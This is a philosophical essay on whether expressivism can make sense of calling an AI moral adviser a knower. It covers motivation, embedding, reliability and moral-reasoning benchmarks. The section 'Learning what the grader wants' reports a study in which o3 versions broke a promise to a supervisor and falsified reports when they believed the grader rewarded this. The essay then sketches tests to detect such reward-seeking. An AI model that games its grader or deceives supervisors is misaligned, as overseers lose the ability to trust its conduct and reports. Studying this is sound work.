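Kappel and Moeller (2014), in *Epistemic expressivism and the argument from motivation*, argue that judging that someone knows that p by itself moves people to stop inquiring into p, and that only desire-like states can move people to act. They add that we can't say what a knowledge claim means without mentioning that judgment, and conclude that expressivism about knowledge claims is right.

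Duval and Côté-Bouchard have a simpler explanation of why people stop inquiring. Someone who judges that Mary knows it is raining also thinks it is raining, so they have the answer they were looking for. Similarly, a person who finds their keys stops searching, and we don't explain this by saying that they have acquired an attitude against searching.

Kappel and Moeller reply that believing something isn't always enough to make people stop inquiring into it. A man may believe that his bank is open on Saturday and still phone to check because he has a large payment to make. They think he keeps checking because he doesn't take himself to know. Boult and Köhler can accept this, since they think that knowledge is itself a goal of inquiry. The man hasn't reached that goal, and he will lose interest in phoning once he thinks he has. An ordinary belief that he knows, together with his original desire,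 would then be enough to end the inquiry. According to *Knowledge*, a book chapter, people can properly take whatever they know as given in every inquiry they are or should be conducting, which is one reason he might treat knowledge as a stopping point.

The detective who says the murderer knows who did it, but keeps investigating, is also evidence against Kappel and Moeller's proposal. Their proposal is about "knows that", not "knows who", so the case isn't a direct counterexample, but it suggests that an inquiry ends when the inquirer gets the answer, regardless of who else has it.

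Christos Kyriacou's work suggests habits as a third candidate. On his account, someone who calls a belief justified endorses the habits that led to it, such as trusting reliable sources. Perhaps endorsing these habits moves the speaker to adopt them too. But a habit of trusting reliable sources has much the same effect as a belief that what they say is probably true. If people can't adopt the belief at will, they presumably can't adopt the habit at will either.

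Habits of inquiry are easier to choose. Anyone can decide to check a website's reputation before acting on its information. But speakers often don't know which habits they would be adopting. Many people would say that Anthony Fauci, as chief medical adviser to the US president, was justified in what he believed about how COVID-19 kills. Few of them could say how he reads an immunology paper or decides when to phone another expert. Leo is in the same position with the adviser. He can approve of its habits in general, but he can't set out to acquire them without knowing what they are.

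Gibbard suggested in 2012 that judgments about what one ought to believe dispose people to respond with "Oops" when they fail to comply. Duval and Côté-Bouchard illustrate this with Michael, who thinks he ought to believe what most life scientists say about COVID-19 vaccines. He learns that most of them consider a certain vaccine safe. When a friend asks whether it is safe, he sincerely says no, and then feels he has made a mistake.

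Duval and Côté-Bouchard agree that people have this feeling, but ask how it changes what they believe. If it is only a vague sense of error, it can't explain why Michael comes to believe that the vaccine is safe rather than, say, that the twelfth president of the United States once had a mustache. If it is a sense that he was wrong about this vaccine in particular, it looks like a belief. Gibbard seems to think that the feeling alerts Michael and that his original judgment then corrects the belief. But then the judgment moves him to believe something, which is the first candidate again.

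Combining the candidates doesn't seem to help. Ridge argued in 2018 that to judge that someone has enough evidence is partly to judge that they have good practical reason to make up their mind and stop inquiring. Duval and Côté-Bouchard are tempted to agree that this avoids their objection to Kappel and Moeller. But on Ridge's account the judgment also motivates people to form a belief, so the problems with that idea apply to his account too.

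### Saying so

The best reply Duval and Côté-Bouchard find for expressivists is that endorsing epistemic norms moves people to speak. In 1990, Gibbard described accepting a moral norm as partly a tendency to avow it in discussion, even when nobody present faces the case being discussed. Someone who endorses an epistemic norm might likewise tend to state it, criticize arguments that break it, and praise those that follow it. If Ben says that the adviser must be reliable because it got his question right, Ana will want to tell him that one case proves nothing.

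This answer has two advantages. People in many cultures, perhaps all, criticize one another's arguments, so the behavior certainly exists. Speaking is also something we can intend to do, so the answer doesn't need a loose notion of motivation.

Still, the behavior may not require a special attitude, since people correct each other about all kinds of things. Julie may attack Michael's argument because it conflicts with her belief that Mary ate an apple two hours ago, and nobody would conclude that beliefs about apples are really desires. A general desire to challenge people who say things we disagree with explains Julie's behavior, and it could also explain why Ana corrects Ben. Ana's view that one case proves nothing might then be an ordinary belief. Duval and Côté-Bouchard don't claim that expressivists can't meet this challenge, but they think it will be difficult. They say the whole view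 may be untenable if expressivists fail.

I think that conclusion is stronger than the argument supports. The general desire explains why Ana speaks up when she disagrees, but that explanation assumes she already disagrees. An expressivist can say that her disagreement with Ben about what makes a judge good enough is a conflict of attitudes, and that the general desire only gives her a reason to mention it. But then the attitude would no longer motivate her by itself, and expressivists would need another way to show that it isn't a belief.

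### Whether relying on the adviser is the missing action

Gibbard's plan to rely suggests an action that Duval and Côté-Bouchard don't test and that looks like a better candidate than those they do. Priya can intend to act on the adviser's answer without having to believe anything at will, and she carries out that intention when she refuses the family's request without phoning the committee.

However, her refusal is poor evidence for Gibbard's view, because the verdict in this case is moral. Priya thinks it would be wrong to hide the diagnosis. According to expressivism about ethics, that judgment alone gives her a motive to refuse, whether or not she thinks anyone knows it. Some of the motivation that seems to come from calling a moral claim knowledge may therefore come from the moral judgment itself.

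A better test is a question on which Priya has no view, such as whether she may tell a patient's sister about a genetic risk. She thinks the adviser knows, so she asks it and does what it says. Until it answers, she has no moral verdict that could motivate her. But a descriptivist can also explain why she follows the adviser's answer. Priya wants to do the right thing and believes that the adviser will tell her what that is. The same desire would lead her to consult a reliable handbook, which nobody thinks has knowledge.

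Outward reliance is also not quite what Gibbard needs. An employee who acts on his boss's sales forecast only for fear of losing his job doesn't think the boss knows. Gibbard needs a plan to let the judgment settle the question in one's own mind, and Boult and Köhler do read him as describing reliance in forming one's own beliefs. But carrying out that plan means coming to believe something, which brings back the problem of believing on purpose.

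Gibbard might propose something in between, such as using the adviser's answer as a premise, which people can do intentionally. But a lawyer can reason from the premise that her client is innocent while privately thinking that he did it, and she would not say that the client's mother, who insists he is innocent, knows that he is.

So planning to rely only partly avoids the objection. Relying is something people can intend to do, unlike the habits and feelings. But people can rely outwardly without thinking that anyone knows, and inward reliance raises the same difficulty as belief. Gibbard's best option is probably to appeal to the state that guides inference, if he can show that it is enough like a plan.

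### Whether expressivists can argue for their view

Several philosophers have argued that epistemic expressivists contradict themselves as soon as they defend their theory, a problem that expressivists about ethics don't face. Kvanvig's version is the simplest:

1. Anyone who argues for a theory presupposes that some claims about good reasons are true, for instance that the evidence supports this theory better than its rivals.
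2. Epistemic expressivists say that such claims are neither true nor false.
3. So epistemic expressivists presuppose something that they deny.

Carter and Chrisman reject the second step. Ayer and other early expressivists did hold that at least some evaluations could not be true, but their successors accept minimalism about truth, so they can call it true that the evidence supports their theory.

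Terence Cuneo allows for this and presses a different point. Expressivists say that there are no epistemic facts, such as the fact that one theory has better support than another, or at least none of the kind realists believe in. Cuneo thinks they must say this from a viewpoint outside ordinary talk of reasons. But nobody can inquire into anything, including the nature of knowledge, without weighing reasons, so there is no such viewpoint to occupy. Carter and Chrisman also consider a version that does without viewpoints:

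1. Some epistemic claims are true.
2. A claim is true if and only if it states a fact.
3. So there are epistemic facts.
4. Expressivists deny that there are epistemic facts.

The third and fourth lines conflict, and expressivists can hardly give up the first. Carter and Chrisman advise them to drop the fourth. Expressivists can accept that there are epistemic facts, as long as "fact" is used in as thin a sense as "true". They can still ask what people are doing when they evaluate beliefs, even while evaluating beliefs themselves. In the same way, a philosopher can study what people do with the word "not", and decide that it doesn't refer to a thing called negativity, while still using the word.

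Carter and Chrisman admit that some expressivists about ethics have talked about two viewpoints, but think expressivists about knowledge should not copy them. Given this reply, expressivists about knowledge must still explain how they differ from realists, but that is an old problem for every kind of expressivist.

Michael Lynch argues that we can't make sense of expressivism about knowledge claims. He says that a belief is correct if and only if it is true. Inquirers aim at correct beliefs, so by inquiring they commit themselves to the value of believing truths. Lynch thinks that expressivists have to step back from every commitment of this kind to state their theory, and that nobody can do that while inquiring.

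Carter and Chrisman reply that "commitment to a value" can mean either valuing something or holding that a value exists as something things can have more or less of. Someone who campaigns for a candidate is committed in the first sense, since the campaigner prefers her, hopes she wins and urges other people to vote for her. It doesn't follow that political value exists as something she has more of than her rivals. Expressivists avoid saying that values exist in the second sense, but they can value true beliefs as much as anyone.

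I think this is a good answer, and Kappel doesn't find the three arguments decisive either. If they had worked, they would also have counted against hybrid accounts, which treat the evaluation as an attitude too. If Ana became an expressivist, she would still have a reason to run the 40 altered cases, because she wants patients to get the right answer and the results bear on whether they will. But she would give up hope of an argument that would convince people whatever norms they accept. Carter and Chrisman say that a proof by contradiction will persuade anyone who has adopted the relevant logic, whether or not a further fact makes that logic correct. Ben may find this disappointing, but that doesn't make the theory inconsistent.

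### "If the adviser knows"

Someone at the hospital might reason as follows:

1. The adviser knows that the doctor must not hide the diagnosis.
2. If the adviser knows this, we need not ask a committee.
3. So we need not ask a committee.

On an expressivist account, a person who says the first sentence endorses relying on the adviser. A person who says only the second doesn't, since Ben could say it and add that the adviser knows nothing. Someone who asks "Does it know?" doesn't endorse relying on the adviser either. But "knows" must mean the same in all three places. If it didn't, "It knows" would not answer the question, and the argument would be no better than the comparison in Woods's *The Frege-Geach Problem*, which infers that Barclays is beside a body of water because it is a bank.

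This is the problem Geach raised for ethics, applied to "knows". The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin compared saying "I know" to saying "I promise", since both give other people one's word. Vaccarino Bremner (2020), in *‘When you (say you) know, you can’t be wrong’*, reports that Geach objected in 1965 that "I know" can also serve as a premise and obey ordinary logical rules. Vaccarino Bremner answers that people seldom use it this way outside philosophy. That may be fair for "I know", but a busy doctor could easily say "If the adviser knows, we need not ask a committee".

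An endorsement is more than an instruction, because an instruction fits even less well directly after "if". We can say "If the family phones, rely on the adviser", but not "If rely on the adviser, we need not ask a committee". Woods makes the same point using orders to fetch beer as an example.

Minimalism about truth doesn't solve the problem. Woods adapts an example from James Dreier in which people use the sentence "Bob is hiyo" only to greet Bob. We can agree that "Bob is hiyo" is true if and only if Bob is hiyo, and still have no idea what someone means by "If Bob is hiyo, then he's in Princeton".

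Expressivists need to explain what the "if" sentence means when the speaker doesn't have the attitude it mentions. Blackburn once proposed that someone who accepts the "if" sentence disapproves of endorsing the adviser's judgment while not accepting that we can do without the committee. If they also accept the first sentence but refuse the conclusion, they have the combination of attitudes they disapprove of. Critics object that a person can do something they disapprove of without making a mistake in logic, as when a man disapproves of lying but lies anyway.

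Gibbard's answer, that complex sentences rule out combinations, does better. If we treat "the adviser knows" as voicing a plan to rely on its judgment, a person could settle the two questions in four ways:

| The adviser's judgment | The committee | After accepting sentence 2 | After also accepting sentence 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan to rely on it | Need not ask | Open | Open |
| Plan to rely on it | Must ask | Ruled out | Ruled out |
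| Reject that plan | Need not ask | Open | Ruled out |
| Reject that plan | Must ask | Open | Ruled out |

Only the first row is consistent with both premises, so a person who accepts them and rejects the conclusion is inconsistent. The words "the adviser knows" separate the top two rows from the bottom two wherever they appear. Someone who asserts them adopts the plan, while someone who uses them after "if" only connects the plan to something else. Woods emphasizes that expressivists can explain a sentence's meaning by the attitude it expresses without saying that the attitude is the meaning.

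The table also helps with the question "Does it know?" A person who asks this wants help choosing between the top rows and the bottom ones. This differs from asking whether to use the adviser, because the art dealer's customer can say that the dealer knew while planning never to listen to him again.

Gibbard assumes that planning to rely on a judgment conflicts with rejecting that plan. We can explain conflicts between beliefs by their contents, since it can't be both raining and not raining. But planning to do something and rejecting that plan seem to be different attitudes toward the same thing. Rejecting a plan also differs from not having one, since before Leo saw the poster he had no plan about the adviser but hadn't rejected one either. Woods notes that expressivists disagree about whether to explain this conflict further or take it as basic. Taking it as basic seems reasonable to me,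 since nobody needs a theory to see that approving of something conflicts with disapproving of it. But a critic who wanted expressivists to explain logic in terms of attitudes may feel that they have assumed part of what they were supposed to explain.

The embedding problem is mainly a problem for pure accounts, because hybrid accounts have less to explain. In the second sentence, "the adviser knows" can contribute the idea that acceptable procedures control its verdict, which can be true or false whether or not anyone asserts it. Someone who asks "Does it know?" is then asking partly about the procedures, which fits Priya's interest in the test results. Woods agrees that hybrid accounts such as Ridge's can handle embedding relatively easily, though Lenman doubts that the beliefs can explain it without help from the attitudes.

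Grajner reduces the role of the attitude further by holding that people who make epistemic judgments convey their attitudes indirectly, much as someone who says "Some of the guests have left" conveys that others are still there. The attitude would then not be part of the sentence's literal meaning, so there would be no puzzle about what happens to it when the sentence follows "if". But this may only move the difficulty. In *Knowledge embedded*, Kindermann (2019) criticizes philosophers who use indirectly conveyed messages to explain why the same knowledge claim can seem right in one setting and wrong in another. He argues that they can't account for "knows" inside longer constructions, including conditionals and expressions of probability. An "if" clause doesn't assert anything, so it is unclear how it could convey such a message.

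Gibbard also has trouble with probability. Ana might say "The adviser probably knows". She isn't expressing a weak or hesitant plan to rely on it, since she may firmly plan to check every answer until she is sure. A hybrid account can explain the remark if she is unsure about a fact, such as whether the adviser follows the patient's wishes or merely sides against families. But if she knows how the adviser works and is only 70 percent sure that comparing cases is a good enough way to reach a moral verdict, her uncertainty is about the endorsement itself, and the beliefs in the hybrid account don't help explain it.

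## What could justify calling an AI a moral knower

If Ana is only 70 percent sure that comparing cases is a good enough way to reach a moral verdict, she can ask what would make her surer. Expressivists don't have to treat all endorsements alike. Leo praised the adviser after seeing its name on a poster, whereas Ana has read its test results, so her praise is better supported. But it isn't obvious what the results give her reason to think. Nobody can check the adviser's answers against the moral facts the way they could check a thermometer against a better one. The same problem arises for people's own moral answers, which is where philosophers first discussed it.

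### Why anyone's moral judgments should be mostly true

Most people think their moral beliefs are largely true. The reliability challenge is to explain how those beliefs came to be true. In *Expressivism and the Reliability Challenge*, Golub points out that the challenger grants that there are moral facts and that our beliefs mostly match them, and asks only for an explanation of the match.

For many subjects, it is easy to explain why so many of people's beliefs are true. Jamie Dreier (2012) gives the example of temperature. Human skin responds to heat, and ancestors who couldn't tell hot from cold left fewer descendants. This explains why so many beliefs about temperature are true, without a separate explanation for each one. Moral beliefs don't seem to have a similar history. In *The Evolutionary Debunking of Quasi-Realism*, Sinclair and Chamberlain (2022) think that evolution probably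 gave people a tendency to believe that incest is wrong, but that the tendency spread because of what the belief made people do, and the belief's accuracy played no part.

Early expressivists could ignore the challenge because they recognized no moral truths for beliefs to match. Quasi-realists do recognize moral truths, and Street argued in 2011 that they therefore face the same problem as realists. Gibbard replied that year by defending moral beliefs from within moral thinking. He started from the judgments people are surest of, such as that nobody has a reason to torture children for fun. Golub answers that the challenger already accepts those judgments and wants to know why people got them right.

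Dreier tried to show that there is nothing to explain. He imagines people who have attitudes such as disapproval but no words for voicing them. They gradually add the words until they talk about moral truth as we do. Nobody would have asked them at the start why their disapproval matched the facts, and Dreier argues that merely adding words can't create a need to explain this. Golub agrees that adding words doesn't create the need, but thinks it was there from the start, because on a minimalist view of truth, to disapprove of lying is already to think it true that lying is wrong.

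Sinclair and Chamberlain add a distinction. A person can have an attitude without endorsing it, as when someone brought up to despise foreigners still feels a contempt that they reject. So the attitudes people would have after careful reflection might not be the ones they ought to have, and it is a fair question why the two should usually coincide. Sinclair and Chamberlain answer it with three claims:

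1. What makes acts right or wrong is, for the most part, ordinary features of them, such as whether they cause pain or help someone survive.
2. Well-informed and impartial reflection usually makes people aware of those features.
3. People who become aware of them in this way usually form appropriate moral beliefs in response.

If all three are true, carefully formed moral beliefs will generally be true. In the case of the hidden diagnosis, a patient who doesn't know she is dying can't choose her treatment or say goodbye to her friends. Someone who thinks carefully about the case will notice this, and most people who notice it conclude that the doctor shouldn't hide the news.

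Golub claimed that certain human tendencies, such as disliking pain and valuing reciprocity, lead people toward moral truth, and that we shouldn't expect to learn why they do. We can fairly ask astrologers how the planets' influence reaches them, because astrological thinking tries to detect what causes things. On an expressivist view, moral thinking serves to coordinate what people do, so we shouldn't expect an account of how it detects moral truths. Sinclair and Chamberlain accept this last point, but they argue that reflection leads to the truth because it puts people in touch with the features that moral truths depend on.

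Their explanation could turn out to be wrong. People who reflect impartially may miss some things that matter, such as what it is like to live through an illness. We might also learn from a better moral outlook that other features matter more. Sinclair and Chamberlain welcome this possibility of error, because they don't think any way of forming moral beliefs is guaranteed to get them right.

### The charge of circularity

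A claim about what makes acts right or wrong is itself a moral claim. Quasi-realists therefore use moral judgment to explain why moral judgment is reliable, and a critic may feel that this is circular.

Sinclair and Chamberlain reply that people do the same with their senses. We explain why eyesight is reliable by describing the cells at the back of the eye, which scientists discovered by using their own eyesight. Anyone who explains why a whole class of beliefs is reliable must use some beliefs from that class. The challenger has also granted that most of our moral beliefs are true, and so has little reason to object when we use one.

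This is a good reply to someone who wants an explanation. It is less effective against someone who doubts that any moral belief is justified, and Sinclair and Chamberlain leave open what we may assume in arguing with that person. It also won't settle a dispute with Caligula. He can say that causing suffering makes acts good, that reflection makes him aware of suffering, and that he responds by approving of it. His explanation has the same form as theirs. They will say that he is wrong about what makes acts good, but that is a moral judgment he rejects.

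The explanation isn't empty, though, because people can discover that it fails in their own case. Suppose a doctor thinks that only her patients' interests should affect what she tells them. Going through her notes, she finds that she is much franker with patients who remind her of her friends. By her own standards, something irrelevant is influencing what she says.

Ana can examine the adviser this way by starting from her view of which features make it wrong to hide a diagnosis, even though she can't prove that view to everyone. She can then ask whether the adviser detects those features and whether its answers depend on them. Tests can help answer both questions.

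If the developer trained the adviser to predict what the panel would decide, then the adviser, unlike a person, has something to track, namely the panel. We can explain why it matches the panel much as we explain why a thermometer matches the temperature. But that explains only its agreement with the panel, and we still have to ask why the panel should be right.

### Whose answers are in the key

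Marking a moral test requires an answer key, which somebody has to write. In *MedEthEx*, an early program described in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, a medical ethicist supplies the answers by working through cases such as a patient refusing treatment. For each possible response, she rates how strongly it bears on four duties, such as respect for autonomy, and says which response is right. The program then looks for a rule that fits all her answers. It can't learn from two ethicists who disagree, so at best it approximates what that one ethicist would say. Someone who thinks she is wrong about refusals of treatment will expect the program to be wrong about them too, and should be more confident of this the better the program has learned from her.

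The adviser matched the panel in 90 of 100 cases. Suppose each case was a yes-or-no question, so that whenever they disagreed, exactly one of them was right. The number of cases the adviser got right then depends on how many the panel got wrong and how many of those errors the adviser shared.

| What Ana thinks of the panel | Cases the adviser got right |
|---|---|
| It was right in all 100 cases | 90 |
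| It was wrong in 10, all of them cases where the adviser disagreed | 100 |
| It was wrong in 10, spread evenly over the 100 | 82 |
| It was wrong in 10, all of them cases where the adviser agreed | 80 |

If the adviser learned from books and articles by people much like the panel's members, it probably shares many of their mistakes, and the true figure is likely to be near the bottom of the table. The developer can't find that figure by running a longer test. With 100 cases, chance alone means the adviser's long-run rate of agreement could be between about 83 and 94 percent. With 900 matches in 1,000 cases, the range would shrink to between 88 and 92 percent. Ana would have a more precise estimate of how often the adviser agrees with the panel, but would learn nothing new about how often the panel is right.

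Most researchers have tested AI systems against a key of this kind. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 on the moral abilities of language models. In 52 of them, researchers compared the model's judgments with reference answers from sources such as paid online workers or experts. Only ten papers tested whether a judgment was reasonable even if it differed from the reference.

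Snoswell and colleagues think reasonable people disagree about most complex moral questions, so there is usually no single right answer to put in the key. They also warn that a majority vote can produce an inconsistent key. Suppose three panel members agree that a doctor may delay bad news if and only if the news would seriously harm the patient and the delay wouldn't affect her treatment. One member thinks both conditions hold, another thinks only the first does, and the third thinks only the second does. Majorities then hold that the news would seriously harm her, that the delay wouldn't affect her treatment, and that the doctor may not delay. An adviser who accepted the panel's rule could not match the key on all three points.

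They would rather ask whether a system's verdicts fall within an acceptable range, whether it gives adequate reasons, whether it treats similar cases alike, and whether its mistakes are understandable. This is probably a better test, but whoever applies it still has to decide what is acceptable and which cases are similar. Ana and Ben might agree on those questions more easily than on the right answer to each case, but they would still be relying on their own moral views.

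Some consistency tests depend less on an answer key of correct moral judgments. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tests five models, including GPT-5.2, for transitivity. A judge who ranks honesty above loyalty and loyalty above obedience should also rank honesty above obedience, whatever the right ranking is. The method requires the probabilities a model gives to each possible next word, so the models had to answer without reasoning first. Failing such a test shows that a system has made a mistake, whatever moral view one holds, but a system that passes may still have abhorrent values that are consistent with each other.

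### The same answers under two keys

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is designed to grade moral reasoning as well as verdicts. Philosophers wrote a checklist for each of 1,000 dilemmas, with 10 to 30 criteria such as whether the response considers everyone affected. Another language model judges whether a response meets each criterion. Strong models met only about 60 to 75 percent of the criteria.

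In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) doubted the checklists. They first asked three leading models to do what the philosophers had done and write a checklist for each of 100 dilemmas. Claude Opus 4.6 covered 89 percent of what the philosophers had listed, GPT-5.4 covered 88 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro 84 percent. The models' ordinary responses to the same dilemmas had scored between 68 and 72 percent, so the models could name many considerations that they left out of those responses.

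Zhu and Lazar then examined the wording of the criteria. *MoReBench* had told its philosophers to write criteria that most good responses would meet, without favoring one line of argument. By that standard, 5,043 of the 11,450 criteria were too specific. Some demanded two things at once. Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 rewrite them and Gemini 3.1 Pro check the rewrites, then regraded the old responses. The average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

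The models' responses hadn't changed, so the whole 18-point gain came from the new scoring key. Zhu and Lazar justify this key by a rule that the old key's writers had accepted, much as one of Blackburn's sailors might replace a plank while standing on another. Someone who thinks a good response should meet the more specific criteria can reject the rule and keep the lower scores.

We have some reason to be wary of the new key. Both models that worked on it were also graded under it, although neither gained much more than the rest. A bigger worry is that Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0 under it, about as well as models many times its size. Zhu and Lazar take this to show that even small models have learned a great deal about morality, but it could also mean that the rewritten criteria are too easy to meet. Nobody gave people the same dilemmas to analyze, so we can't say whether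 70 or 89 percent would be a good score for a person.

The study gives Ana reason to expect the adviser to mention most of what matters in a case. Zhu and Lazar don't claim to show what leads a model to its judgment, and they restrict their conclusion to tidy written dilemmas.

### What people prefer to read

Researchers can also evaluate answers without an answer key by asking people which ones they prefer. In 2025, Danica Dillion and colleagues reported that people rated moral advice from GPT-4o as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice from The Ethicist, a column in *The New York Times* by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. This early result concerns perceived expertise, meaning how expert the advice seems to its readers.

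Whether advice seems expert may depend on its style. In a 2023 pilot study for *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, researchers asked people with experience of ethical decisions whether Appiah's advice or GPT-4's was more useful for 20 dilemmas from the same column. They first showed GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies so that it would write in a similar style. This makes the comparison fairer, but the participants were still judging usefulness. A patient may find it useful to hear that she has nothing to feel guilty about, whether or not that is true.

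In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) asked raters narrower questions, such as which of two responses better identified the morally important features of a case. They compared six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with members of the public. In the first experiment, which used 12 cases from published research, no model did significantly worse than the public on any question, and several did better. Based on the ratings, GPT-4o would beat the human response at identifying the morally important features about 58 percent of the time.

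The models may have been trained on published cases, which also usually leave out irrelevant details. For the second experiment, Kilov and colleagues therefore prepared 12 new cases from unpublished stories, removed morally loaded words, and left the important details among unimportant ones. Three of the six models now did significantly worse than the public at picking out what mattered, while the other three did about as well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst, and would win only about 41 percent of comparisons with the public on this task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash also did significantly worse at judging how much each feature mattered. Raters saw no significant difference between models and people in explaining why the features mattered or in reaching a clear conclusion.

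These are small differences on 24 cases, most about personal relationships. The researchers also chose the best of several human responses to each case, and the six models date from 2024 and early 2025. Still, the result matters for Ana, because the panel's 100 cases may have been tidy summaries too. On the ward, the fact that a patient has twice asked to see her own chart might be on page 14 of the nursing notes, with nothing to mark it as important.

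Professional philosophers also took part in the second experiment, and the raters judged their responses no better than the public's. Kilov and colleagues are inclined to think this is because philosophers have no more moral skill than other people, but it may be because raters from the general public don't recognize the skill. To choose between these explanations, we would have to decide for ourselves which responses were better, since a rating is useful evidence about the adviser only to someone who trusts the raters.

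### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Even if Ana trusts both the key and the raters, she still has to ask what produces the adviser's answers, because Ridge's account requires that procedures she endorses control them. In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Julia Haas and colleagues, several of them at Google DeepMind, made a similar distinction between moral performance and moral competence. A system performs well if it produces appropriate answers, but it is competent only if it produces them based on the considerations that matter morally. The philosopher Joshua May, a coauthor, told UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news service, that researchers who credit models with moral expertise presume "a capacity that we don't have tests for".

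*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that some people reserve the word "competence" for agents who can take responsibility and care about others, and that current models don't qualify in that sense. Ana's claim that the adviser knows something requires less than that, since she could also say that a person who cared about nobody knows that hiding the diagnosis is wrong.

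Haas and colleagues describe several obstacles to testing competence. One, which *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) calls the facsimile problem, is that a model may imitate moral reasoning it has read without any stable commitments behind it. The remedy is to test models on cases nobody has discussed before. The paper's example involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother.

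Another obstacle is that models can give different answers when only the form of the question changes. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabeling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' judgments. They concluded that earlier claims about the models' moral preferences could not stand. Zhu and Lazar mention a 2026 study in which morally irrelevant emotional details shifted models' judgments by more than 30 percent, even in fairly clear cases.

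Testers should therefore change many features of a case, both relevant and irrelevant, and see which changes affect the verdict. A lie to one's spouse becomes more acceptable if it protects a surprise party, but not if it happens on a Monday. In the 40 altered cases, Ana and Ben varied the patient's wishes and the family's insistence, but not the labels on the answer options. If the adviser says "no" when the options are "yes" and "no", but chooses "the doctor may" when they are labelled "A" and "B", then its verdict depends partly on the labels.

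A good result on such a test is direct evidence of what produces the verdicts, which another 100 matches with the panel would not be. But the testers need moral views here too. They can easily decide that the day of the week is irrelevant, but it's harder to decide whether the family's religion is. Haas and colleagues recognize that such matters vary between cultures, and don't think a cleverer test would remove the difficulty. May doesn't believe any current system is morally competent, though he thinks future ones might be.

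The reasons a system gives for its verdict show how it reached that verdict only if they actually produced it. Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers. Researchers had asked models for justifications in 33 of them and judged the quality of the reasoning in 27, but they had not checked in any of them whether the justifications produced the verdicts. A system could write an excellent paragraph about patients' rights after settling the question in some other way, as people sometimes do.

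### Learning what the grader wants

A developer often trains a system by having an automatic grader score its answers and strengthening whatever scores well. The system may then learn to do what the developer intended or to do whatever gets a high score. As long as the intended behavior gets high scores, nobody can tell which of the two the system learned by watching it.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as articles and memos, which implied that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leaders want honesty. They trained the other on documents that swapped these preferences. They then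 gave both copies a test in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool but could finish its task only by using it.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise after learning that the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise after learning that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Each figure comes from about 300 attempts. The late version kept its promise nine times in ten when it believed honesty was to its advantage, and anyone who saw only those attempts might have called it trustworthy. Højmark and colleagues found a similar pattern when they gave the model a reason to falsify reports.

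The study is the most direct evidence discussed here about what produces a model's behavior, but OpenAI never released the versions it tested, and the training OpenAI gives models before release might change the result. The tests were mostly about writing computer code. Højmark and colleagues can't rule out that something else in the invented documents favored one side, though they matched the two sets closely. They don't claim that all models behave like this in all settings.

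Ana should ask whether the adviser is in a similar position, with the panel as its grader. Suppose she is 70 percent confident that it responds to patients' interests and 30 percent confident that it has instead learned what panels like. Either kind of adviser would match the panel about 90 times in 100. Because the score is equally likely on both hypotheses, neither it nor a second test of the same kind should change her confidence.

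She could learn more by copying the method. Testers would lead one copy of the adviser to believe that its graders reward siding with families, and another that they reward siding with patients. Say that an adviser which responds to patients' interests would give both copies' users nearly the same advice nine times in ten, and that one which had learned to please would do so only one time in ten. If the two copies did give nearly the same advice, Ana's confidence should rise to

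0.7 × 0.9 ÷ (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1),

or about 95 percent.

The testers would have to write the documents carefully. A good judge who hears that experienced physicians side with families has some reason to reconsider, because the physicians may have noticed something the judge missed. An adviser that changed its answer for that reason might be showing good sense. Højmark and colleagues had a similar problem when their models inferred one authority's preferences from another's, and they solved it by making the authorities' preferences conflict. Ana's documents should likewise state that the graders reward siding with families although the physicians think it wrong.

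A wish to please doesn't always exclude knowledge either. A medical student may learn why patients should hear their diagnosis only because her professor will ask about it, and still know it by the end of the year. The adviser's readiness to drop its verdict if the graders' taste changed, even if nothing about the patient did, counts against calling it a knower.

### One piece of evidence among others

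Priya can't wait until all these tests are done. Tonight she has the adviser's answer, her own opinion, and perhaps a colleague's. In *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025), Benjamin Lange defends a total evidence view, on which an AI system's answer is one reason for the user to weigh with the rest. He rejects the view that the answer should replace the user's own reasons when the system is more reliable than the user. Lange writes about knowledge in general, but his proposal applies easily to moral advice.

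Suppose Priya has no idea whether she may tell a patient's sister about a genetic risk, so her odds are 1 to 1. The adviser, which she thinks is right nine times in ten, says she may not, making the odds 9 to 1 against telling. A colleague who is right three times in four says she may, which lowers the odds to 3 to 1 against, or a 75 percent chance that she may not tell. If the ethics committee, which is right four times in five, agrees with the colleague, the odds against telling become 3 to 4, and Priya should lean slightly toward telling, even though she gave the adviser more weight than either the colleague or the committee.

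The sum is correct only if the three reach their answers independently. If the adviser learned its ethics from this committee's past decisions, its agreement with the committee adds very little, because its answer partly repeats the committee's own views. Priya could make a similar mistake with reasons. Suppose the adviser persuades Priya by pointing out that the patient spoke to her doctor in confidence. If Priya then counts the adviser's verdict as a further reason at full weight, she has counted the confidentiality twice.

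Priya may not be crediting the adviser with knowledge when she uses it this way. On Kappel's account she isn't, at least while she is at 75 percent, because someone who attributes knowledge treats the question as closed, and she is still collecting opinions. On Gibbard's account, she would have to let the adviser's judgment settle the question for her, but she lets it shift her view only part of the way. She could give the same weight to the box with two lights if its record were as good.

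But if all three sources agree, the odds are 9 × 3 × 4, or 108 to 1, and Priya may reasonably stop asking. She might even say that she now knows. It wouldn't follow that the adviser or the colleague knew, since each source may have been good enough only in combination with the others.

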